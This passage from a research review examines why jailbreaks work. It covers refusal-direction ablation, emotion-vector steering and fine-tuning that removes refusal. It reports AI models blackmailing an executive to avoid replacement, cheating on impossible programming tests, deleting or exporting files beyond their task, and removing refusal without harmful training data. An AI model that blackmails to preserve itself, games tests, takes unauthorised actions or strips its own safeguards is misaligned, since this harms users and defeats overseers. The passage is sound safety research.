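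Ordinary models also show some activity of this kind. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a toxic persona feature responds more to persona jailbreaks than to other kinds. But a prompt about a villain could activate such a feature simply because the model is processing the description. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiments, adding a persona alone raised harmful compliance only slightly. GCG needs no persona, so a hostile character can't explain why jailbreaks work in general.

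A persona could still add a drive to harm in some cases. To show this, researchers would need to give an ordinary safety-trained model the persona and test it on neutral prompts. Even if its answers were harmful, a model told to play a cruel character might be following the instruction to stay in role.

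## What happens when refusal is removed

A jailbreak prompt adds text that may push a model towards an answer as well as weaken its refusal. Refusal ablation leaves the prompt unchanged and removes one component of the model's activations. It is the closest researchers come to a lesion study, in which neurologists infer what a part of the brain does from how patients behave after losing it. If only restraint prevented a harmful answer, removing it should be enough to produce one.

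### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. At many points in each network, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They chose the resulting vector that controlled refusal best without disturbing other behaviour. They then removed its direction from every activation x by replacing x with x − (r · x) r, where r is the chosen vector scaled to unit length.

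An example with invented numbers shows why ablation affects harmful requests most. Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 6 onto the refusal direction and a harmless one has a projection of 1. Ablation lowers both to 0, so the harmful request changes much more than the harmless one. Subtracting 6 from both would also lower the harmful request to 0, but it would push the harmless one to −5, a value activations don't normally have. When the team tried both edits on Llama-3 8B, the model's prediction error on its own normal responses rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after ablation, but to 0.441 after subtraction.

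The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablation made them refuse far less often. In Llama-3 8B, refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of responses a separate classifier labelled unsafe rose from 3% to 85%. The ablated model could still write its usual refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, so ablation doesn't work simply by blocking stock phrases.

The team also added the direction while models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

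The results varied much more on HarmBench, where a classifier judged the answers to 159 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully. Some tests included the model's default system message.

| Model | Original | Ablated, with system message | Ablated, without system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
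| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's system message contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's contains very little. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone did not seem to explain the difference between the two model families, and they suggest that the families respond differently to system messages in general. Ablated Llama-2 models mostly stayed safe when instructed to. Some restraint may have survived the edit, or the models may simply have been following instructions. If they were, the same tendency that makes a model answer a harmful request can also make it decline one.

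### Harmful answers without harmful examples

Finding the refusal direction requires examples of harmful requests but not of harmful answers. Ablating it therefore gives the model no harmful answers to learn from, unlike a fine-tuning attack, which trains the model on many of them and might teach it to behave badly. The model must therefore already have had the ability to write harmful answers and the readiness to write them on request.

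In the toy model, ablation sets the restraint H to zero, leaving only the drive D. If ablation removed all of Qwen 7B's restraint, the 79.2% success rate with the system message corresponds to an average D of about 1.3 on these requests. This would mean that the model already had a fairly strong tendency to answer them before ablation, but refusal overrode it.

Work on political censorship supports the same inference. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), researchers removed a direction associated with censorship from four models and tested them on 32 prompts. Three of the models then gave accurate factual answers. Removing a direction cannot add facts about history to a model, so these models must have stored them before the edit.

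A model that answers instead of refusing does not always produce harmful content. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that 16.8% of responses from a newer set of ablated models were neither refusals nor harmful.

### Does an ablated model still recognise wrongdoing?

Ablation might work by preventing the model from recognizing harm instead of weakening its restraint. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they call "refusal" could represent harm or danger, and the answer about yoga would be consistent with this. If so, the edit in the toy model would switch off the gate g and leave H unchanged, with the same effect on the success rate.

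In one informal test, they gave Llama-3 8B five requests and asked which it should accept and which it should reject. The ablated version chose the same three to reject as the original, including one for instructions to make a petrol bomb. But its reasons made little sense. It said the petrol bomb request was a factual question but did not call for a creative response. The model may have been repeating a description of its own behaviour that it had learned in training.

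Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested moral judgement more systematically, with 48 multiple-choice scenarios. In OLMo-3, a small open model, ablation reduced refusals of borderline and harmful requests from 25% to zero, but accuracy on the moral scenarios hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The next table compares three model families on a different set of harmful requests.

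| Model | Refusals, before → after | Moral judgement accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

The changes in moral judgement for OLMo and Qwen were within the range produced by removing random directions, but Llama's was far outside it. A half-strength version of the edit lowered Llama's accuracy by about 8 points while the model still refused 90% of the harmful requests. Ablation therefore damaged Llama's moral judgement before it visibly affected refusal, and even the full-strength edit only halved refusal.

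To find out why, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, such as requests for help with embezzling from an employer and with keeping honest records. In OLMo, swapping a broad set of moral directions reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, so removing refusal leaves most moral judgement in place. In Llama, a similar swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, which suggests that its refusals draw on much more of the model's moral information. The difference between the two effects in OLMo is uncertain because it rests on a few dozen pairs of requests, and the margin of error for one estimate of it includes zero.

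For OLMo and Qwen, these results favour a loss of restraint over a general loss of moral recognition. They aren't conclusive, because a model could judge written scenarios correctly and still fail to recognise harm in a request it is about to answer. The separate harmfulness direction measures that recognition more directly.

It is also unclear how much of this restraint comes from safety training. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activated the refusal direction in base models, and concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. Reblitz-Richardson calculated a direction separately in the OLMo-3 base model and found that its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction was only 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance but far from a match. The two results may be compatible, since a base model can separate harmful from harmless prompts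 along the refusal direction even if the main difference between the prompts lies along another direction.

### The same training, different weaknesses

Removing refusal had a more uniform effect in small models with nearly identical training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied one-billion-parameter models, some of which differed only in the random choices made during training. They gave 150 models the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

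Models built on the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. The jailbreaks that work on a model therefore depend partly on chance differences in its pretraining, even when the data and the safety training are the same.

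The team then ablated the refusal direction in twelve of these models, which came from three pretraining runs. On plain harmful requests, the average rate of non-refusal rose from 26.4% to 94.1%, and each model's rate rose by a factor of between 2.8 and 4.3. As a control, the team removed a random direction from three of the models, which changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so general damage from editing a network does not fully explain the loss of refusal. When the team took the direction from the same place in every model, instead of the best place in each, the rate at least doubled in only ten of the twelve.

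Each pretraining run also produced its own version of the direction. These versions were almost perpendicular, and removing one run's version from another run's model had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues then found a rotation that aligned one model's activations with another's. After that rotation, a direction taken from another model had on average 90% of the effect of the model's own. The models seem to have developed similar mechanisms in different parts of their activation spaces.

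These results measure refusal, not the harmfulness of the answers, and much larger models may behave differently. But they are strong evidence that small models with ordinary safety training have a readiness to comply that refusal normally overrides.

### Do jailbreak prompts have the same effect?

If jailbreak prompts weaken refusal the way ablation does, the signal along the refusal direction should be weaker when they succeed. Arditi and colleagues tested this in a small Qwen model with one attack, a string of mostly meaningless text added to harmful requests. The string reduced the signal to close to its level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal normally attended to the request, but with the attack they attended to the added string instead.

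This result comes from one string in one model. When He and colleagues tested the same kind of attack, GCG, on Llama-2-7B, the main refusal head stayed fully active. The attack may work differently in the two models, or the activity of one head may not reliably reflect the overall refusal signal.

Chang and colleagues provide broader evidence from twelve models. In each model, jailbreak prompts with a weaker refusal signal were more likely to get an answer, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Because a prompt's topic or some other property could affect both the signal and the chance of an answer, the team also compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on identical prompts. The model with the weaker refusal signal on a prompt tended to be the one that answered it. The strength of this link was 0.36 in the first twelve models, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. It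 was 0.58 in a new set of models, measured at a second place in the network that the team had chosen in advance.

A weaker refusal signal accounts for much of the difference between jailbreaks that succeed and those that fail, but not all of it. These comparisons are also correlational, so a stronger drive to answer could be lowering the signal. Ablation avoids this ambiguity because researchers remove the signal directly.

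### More than one direction

Later studies have complicated the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … (with no λ below zero)

also controls refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A difference of averages therefore picks out one useful direction among many.

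Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 of these directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful requests but also of harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core shared by all the refusals, plus category-specific parts that mostly affect the style of the refusal. Some refusal components remained after ablation.

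In at least one newer model, no single direction was enough to remove refusal. Reblitz-Richardson tried three candidates on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. One reversed 4% of refusals and another reversed none. The third removed 88%, but only by making the model's output incoherent. Even in OLMo, where ablation eliminated refusal, many parts of the network help produce the refusal signal. The ten most important attention heads accounted for 45% of the heads' contribution, and it took 67 to reach 80%.

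Incomplete ablation can make a model's drive to comply look weaker than it is. Suppose a request has a drive D of 2, and ablation lowers restraint H from 5 to 2 instead of to zero. The model answers half the time, and a researcher who assumes that all restraint is gone will conclude that D is 0. Llama's remaining refusals could therefore come from restraint that ablation missed rather than from a weak drive to answer. If ablation only weakens restraint, the success rate afterwards sets a lower limit on the drive.

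### Stock-market optimism

Ablation can affect more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that models performed about as well as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. But their scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The team points out that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

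Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used a task far from those topics. Two models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, read reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. Fafuła ran the original and ablated versions of both models five times per company in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Short-term share prices are so hard to predict that a consistent difference between versions should reflect the models' inclinations rather than their skill.

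The ablated versions predicted a market rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Ablation raised the models' average confidence, which they rated from 0 to 1, by 0.109 in Qwen but lowered it by 0.008 in Gemma. When the models had to state a weakness in their own decision, both ablated versions used fewer words that expressed uncertainty.

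Fafuła argues that disinhibition cannot explain this pattern. The original models never refused the task, so ablation could not have released an opinion that refusal was hiding. Disinhibition should also have made both models more confident, but one became more confident and the other less. Fafuła concludes that ablation damaged an unrelated part of the models' decision-making.

The conclusion is plausible, but neither argument establishes it. A model that never refuses may still have the toy model's ungated restraint, which acts on every prompt and could make its forecasts more cautious. Disinhibition doesn't predict that confidence will rise in every model. In the I3 Model, weaker inhibition lets through whatever urge was already there, and that urge could differ between two models. Gemma's confidence also fell by less than one point on a hundred-point scale, so the contrast is mostly between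 a clear rise in one model and almost no change in the other. The effect on optimism was larger and more consistent. Optimism rose in both models, as one would expect if safety training had made both cautious and ablation removed some of that caution.

The experiment cannot distinguish this from side effects of the editing. It did not test models edited along a random direction, so a different edit of the same size might also have made the models more optimistic. Both ablated models came from one publisher that has not fully disclosed its method, and the edits may have done more than remove refusal. Fafuła also notes that the optimism could be part of a general shift towards positive or agreeable answers.

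Predicting that a share will rise is not harmful, so the study does not show an added drive to harm. But the result weakens the comparison between ablation and a clean lesion. If an ablated model behaves badly on a neutral prompt, the cause could be a drive that restraint had suppressed or a side effect of the edit.

### Unprompted harm after ablation

There is little direct evidence on whether ablated models cause harm that nobody asked for. Arditi and colleagues compared the original and ablated versions of Llama-3 8B on a random sample of harmless prompts, including a request for foods native to Mexico. The answers were nearly indistinguishable and often identical. The toy model predicts this result if ablation removes restraint and there is no general drive to harm behind it. But the published examples are few and ordinary, so a rare tendency to cause harm would not show up in them.

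*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) is a harder test. The models' job was to summarise and log confidential company documents, but they also had tools for sending emails and for exporting, altering or deleting files. Half of the 128 scenarios contained evidence of serious wrongdoing by the company, and the other half ordinary business information. A run counted as misaligned if the model exported, altered or deleted files, or contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists.

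The study compares four models with "abliterated" versions, but the table omits two of these versions because they belong to the Dolphin series and were probably made by fine-tuning. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) warns more generally that published research does not verify every model with that label. Keluskar and colleagues report rates for the wrongdoing scenarios and for all scenarios together. Half the scenarios involve wrongdoing and half involve ordinary documents, so the rate for ordinary documents is twice the overall rate minus the wrongdoing rate.

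| Misaligned runs, original → ablated | Documents with wrongdoing | Ordinary documents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 57.8% → 30.9% | 29.0% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 52.5% → 64.1% | 42.1% → 16.9% |

When the documents contained wrongdoing, ablating refusal made misaligned actions less common in Gemma and more common in Qwen. Much of Gemma's decrease came from contacting outsiders less often, in 6.9% of runs rather than 43.4%. Keluskar and colleagues think safety training had encouraged this whistleblowing by teaching the model to care about the public. If so, ablation removed a motive for acting without permission. Whether whistleblowing counts as harm is debatable.

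Qwen's increase is closer to unprompted harm. The model contacted outsiders slightly less often after ablation, so the additional misaligned runs must have involved exporting, altering or deleting files. Some of the documents describe executives' decisions to destroy records, and Qwen may have treated these as instructions.

The ordinary documents are the better test of a general drive to harm, because they contain nothing that would prompt drastic action. Misaligned runs on these documents fell slightly in Gemma and by more than half in Qwen. Part of Qwen's drop may reflect lower reliability, since the ablated model completed its assigned logging in 74.8% of all runs, down from 97.3%. Neither model showed the increase that a hidden drive to harm would have produced, but two models and one kind of office work are a small sample.

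## What happens when desperation, anger or hostility is amplified

Ablation removes restraint and leaves whatever drive the model already had. Researchers can also do the reverse by steering a model towards a state such as desperation without changing its refusal training. Any increase in harm could come from a stronger drive, a weaker restraint or both, so what the model does matters as much as how often it does harm.

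### Vectors for 171 emotion words

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "nervous" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences each one. For each emotion, it wrote 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics.

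They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get the vector for "desperate", they averaged the activations over the desperate stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This subtraction removes what the emotional stories have in common, so the vector represents what distinguishes desperation from other emotions. They also removed the main ways activations vary on emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect something other than emotion.

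The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, including the emotions of other people it describes, rather than recording a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

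Steering with a vector also changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities, which ranged from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average. On the usual chess scale, a drop of that size means that an activity previously chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen 15% of the time. The vector made activities less appealing on average, which is different from making harmful ones more appealing.

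### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a blackmail test in which Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude read that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does so.

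The "desperate" vector first became active while the model read other people's desperate emails. It spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. Steering showed that the link was causal. Adding "desperate" raised the blackmail rate and adding "calm" lowered it, while subtracting "calm" produced especially extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

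Nobody asked for the blackmail, so it is unprompted harm. But the prompt is far from neutral, because it includes a threat, a deadline and a secret to exploit. The blackmail rate alone also can't show whether desperation strengthened a drive or weakened restraint.

The cheating results give a better idea of what kind of drive it might be. The researchers set programming tasks whose tests the model could not pass honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. In one example, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the shortcut worked. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Cheating on a programming exercise doesn't hurt anyone the way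 blackmailing the executive does, so desperation seems to have strengthened an ordinary drive to get past an obstacle by any available means, with harm as a side effect.

Someone monitoring only the model's text could not always have told what state was behind its cheating. Reducing "calm" led the model to cheat amid outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical.

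### Less nervous, more angry

Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. If general agitation were behind the behaviour, making the model less nervous should have reduced blackmail, as making it calmer did. Anthropic suggests that the change removed the model's hesitation. This looks like a loss of restraint, with nervousness normally helping to stop the model from acting on an inclination it already has. But this is an inference from one behaviour, and subtracting "nervous" may also add something like boldness, which could be a drive.

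In a later model, some unpleasant states also seem to support restraint. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects. DeWall and colleagues described reconsideration as a similar restraint on human aggression. Calm reduced blackmail in one Claude model, but related states increased destructive actions in another, so no emotion vector simply restrains or drives harmful behaviour.

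Anger had an even less regular effect. At moderate strength, it increased blackmail. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail might have recorded this change as an improvement. Revealing the secret hurt the executive without helping the model avoid replacement, so this is the study's strongest hint of a drive to harm for its own sake. However, strong steering could also have disrupted the planning that blackmail requires, leaving the model to use the secret in the crudest way.

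In ordinary use, the "angry" vector can also be active when a model objects to harm. When a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer users who spent heavily, the vector was active throughout the reasoning in which the model identified the request as harmful. High activity in this vector is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is about to do harm.

### The same dial in a smaller model

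*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a small independent study, ran a similar blackmail test on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The study built a single direction from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation in desperate and calm terms. It also checked whether the steered model still wrote sensibly.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
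| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

With 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise from 67% to 80% is a difference of two or three runs. The fall under calm is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. At double strength, calm eliminated blackmail and most of the output still made sense, whereas random directions of the same size made the model produce nonsense. That is fair evidence that calm had a specific effect, although the author didn't test random directions at the lower strength. The absence of blackmail under strong desperation means almost nothing, because the model was too incoherent to attempt it.

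The study also found a direction that, by the end of the model's reasoning, partly predicted whether the model would blackmail. Adding or subtracting this direction made little difference. Removing it cut blackmail to zero, but only by making every output incoherent. Yet the direction was similar to the desperate–calm direction, which did change behaviour (their cosine similarity was about 0.75). The author steered the two at different layers and strengths and can't say which difference matters. A direction that predicts harmful behaviour may therefore not be useful for controlling it.

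### Hostility towards strangers

The blackmail tests include a motive for harm in the scenario. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how a state affects responses to neutral prompts. It simulated a town of 25 characters, each run by a language model and assigned to one of two groups, to study how perceived threats lead to conflict.

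To get a hostility vector, they gave the model everyday encounters between members of the two groups, such as at work or in a café. They told it to respond with hostility in some cases and without it in others, then took the difference between the average activations. They steered the model on new encounters and rated its responses for hostility from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 with the vector added and 1.40 with it subtracted. The small drop from subtraction is expected if there was little hostility to remove.

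This resembles the toy model's added drive to harm. It is much weaker evidence that safety training had been holding back hostility, because the vector came from responses the model gave when told to be hostile. Adding the vector may have much the same effect as giving the model that instruction. The model was also writing the actions of fictional townspeople, and it might treat hostility differently when speaking as an assistant.

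Vectors for perceived threat, which is closer to a provocation than to hostility itself, had much smaller effects. The researchers derived them from statements that the other group endangered a character's safety and resources, or its values and traditions. Steering with the safety and resources vector raised hostility by 0.55 standard deviations, and steering with the values and traditions vector raised it by 0.78. The hostility vector, which was derived from aggressive responses, raised it by 5.22.

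### Pain and harmful buttons

A direction for pain had larger effects, even though it came from sentences about suffering rather than hurting others. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and another 100 about neutral events and things easily confused with pain, such as fear and anger. They subtracted the average activations for the second set from those for the first to get a pain direction in each of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

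They first added it while the models continued neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, every model's text went from vague discomfort to worthlessness and failure, and eventually to repetition or nonsense. The distress was mostly about the speaker, with little sign of a wish to hurt anyone else.

The team then gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5 a choice between two buttons. These models had extra training so that they wouldn't answer every question about their own state with a stock denial, and they may therefore not behave like the released versions. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first button.

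| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

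When the researchers added a promise that deleting the photos would relieve the model's pain, it chose that button less often (55% of the time instead of 75%), so it was not trying to escape the state. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed at 69%, so it had not become generally incompetent either. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly disrupts harm avoidance, which this report calls a loss of restraint.

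But lost restraint can't be the whole explanation. A model that merely ignored the consequences should delete the photos about as often as the spam. This one chose the photos 94% of the time, so something must have pushed it towards the harmful button. When asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse, which suggests that it did not prefer harm. Steering with the pain direction may make the model pick whichever option sounds more painful, whatever the question.

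The effect also depended on keeping the steering within a narrow range of strengths. At half the chosen strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on which button was listed first. Without steering, the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 trials using conversations in which users insulted or manipulated it. The pain direction is active in these conversations, so its natural level was evidently not enough to produce the behaviour.

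### Distress without steering

Some models can reach an extreme state through conversation alone. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, the average score for Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of its conversations reached at least 5. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, that share was below 1%.

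Repeated rejection contributed more to frustration than being stuck did. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", frustration stayed flat. Gemma's own earlier replies also contributed. By the fifth turn, about 80% of its replies to the puzzles scored at least 5, compared with about 14% when the researchers hid its earlier replies.

Post-training seems to have increased this tendency in Gemma. When the researchers started replies with neutral text, the base version expressed high frustration in 2% of continuations and the post-trained version in 6%. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Post-training can therefore strengthen a state like distress as well as restrain it.

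The training was also easy to correct. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calmer reply in 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, and the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests. Internal signals for negative emotion fell too, which suggests that the correction did not just suppress outward signs of emotion.

Even at its most distressed, Gemma mostly apologised and criticised itself. In one exchange, Gemini Flash said it would stop responding to messages that told it only that it was wrong. In that case distress made the model less compliant, whereas a jailbreak makes a model more compliant. These tests gave the models little opportunity to hurt anyone, so distress might still increase harm in a setting like the blackmail test.

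### What else a vector may carry

A vector built from stories about desperate characters may capture some of what they do as well as how they feel. Such characters often lie, steal or make threats, so adding the vector could make blackmail more likely simply because their stories tend to continue that way. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their vectors probably still contain unrelated features of the stories. *Sparse Autoencoder Emotion Analysis in Gemma 3 1B* adds that the study used only one method to extract them.

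One vector can also change several behaviours at once. *The Geometry of Yes* points out that suppressing vectors for pleasant emotions makes a model less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) but also harsher. If such an edit makes a model more harmful, the cause could be hostility or just a weaker tendency to please. Comparisons with people are also uncertain. Stanford's Luo Lab, in *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

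Most of these experiments also concern agents under pressure or simulated characters, whereas a jailbreak involves a user who asks for something harmful. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that successful jailbreaks activate desperation or hostility, and that suppressing that activity restores refusal. But steering can also weaken safety without inducing an emotional state. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered three open models towards complying with harmless requests, and all three became more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

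Tagliabue and colleagues did include one choice that resembles a jailbreak, between carrying out a harmful request and declining it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen carried it out 9% of the time without steering and 60% of the time when steered along the pain direction. But random directions of the same size raised the rate to 41%, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Strong steering in almost any direction easily disrupted refusal in this model, so researchers can't learn much about a particular emotion from a rise in harmful compliance unless they compare it with the effect of random directions.

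## Training that strips away refusal

Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas the effects of steering end when researchers stop adding the direction. Training on harmful answers might also do more than remove refusal, because the model could acquire a tendency to cause harm.

### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on three kinds of data: ten harmful requests with compliant answers; ten examples with no harmful content that taught the model to put obedience first; and Alpaca, a large collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 new harmful instructions and counted the responses that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

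| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten obedience examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

Only the first set contained harmful answers, yet the obedience examples had about as large an effect. A model can therefore become harmfully compliant without training on harmful answers. The test prompts for the obedience-trained models also restated their role, but the same reminder had no effect on the original models, so the training contributed to the effect.

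Qi and colleagues suggested that training on ordinary data weakens refusal either because the model forgets its safety training or because helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. In the toy model, forgetting would lower the restraint H, and a stronger tendency to help would raise the drive D. They did not test which happened. They also tested the models only on harmful requests, so they could not detect unprompted harm of the kind seen in emergent misalignment.

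### Recognising harm after training

Fine-tuning can change more than refusal. Researchers who attribute harmful compliance to lost restraint alone therefore need evidence that the model still recognises harm or that a small repair restores refusal.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on recognition. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. For each original model, they trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifier works on a fine-tuned version only if that version still represents harm in much the same way. This makes the test stricter than training a new classifier, which could find the information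 even if it had moved.

They measured how well the classifier separated the two kinds of request as

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

and divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before. A result of 1 means that nothing was lost. In 84 of the 138 models, harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the median share of the separation that remained.

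| Fine-tuned models | Last token of the request | Last formatting token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Even a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests still separated them from harmless ones at the end of the request. But just before the reply, the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to about half in the models with weakened refusal. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

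Training on harmful data seems to leave a model's recognition of harm in place too. Zhao and colleagues had found that it barely changes a model's judgement of harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models on harmful examples until the models complied with 97% to 98% of one set of harmful requests. Classifiers could still identify harmful requests from the later layers, scoring above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. The information was therefore still present, but it may have changed form, because the team trained new classifiers for each model.

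These results have limits. When Cao and colleagues used requests from unfamiliar collections, the separation at the end of the request fell to 0.84 of its original value in models with weakened refusal. Fine-tuning also made an unrelated property, the length of the request, harder to read just before the reply, so some of the change there is general disturbance. However, the harmfulness signal followed refusal much more closely than the length signal did. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that base models without safety training separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well, so the surviving separation probably comes from pretraining and may play no part in refusal.

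### Weaker refusal or a stronger push to comply

A fading signal just before the reply could mean that refusal has weakened or that something else has overridden it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured both sides in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training. After they trained it on 100 ordinary examples, its attack success rate rose from 0% to 59.6%. At each layer, they converted the activation into scores for possible next words and calculated

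margin = (highest score for a refusal word) − (highest score for a compliance word)

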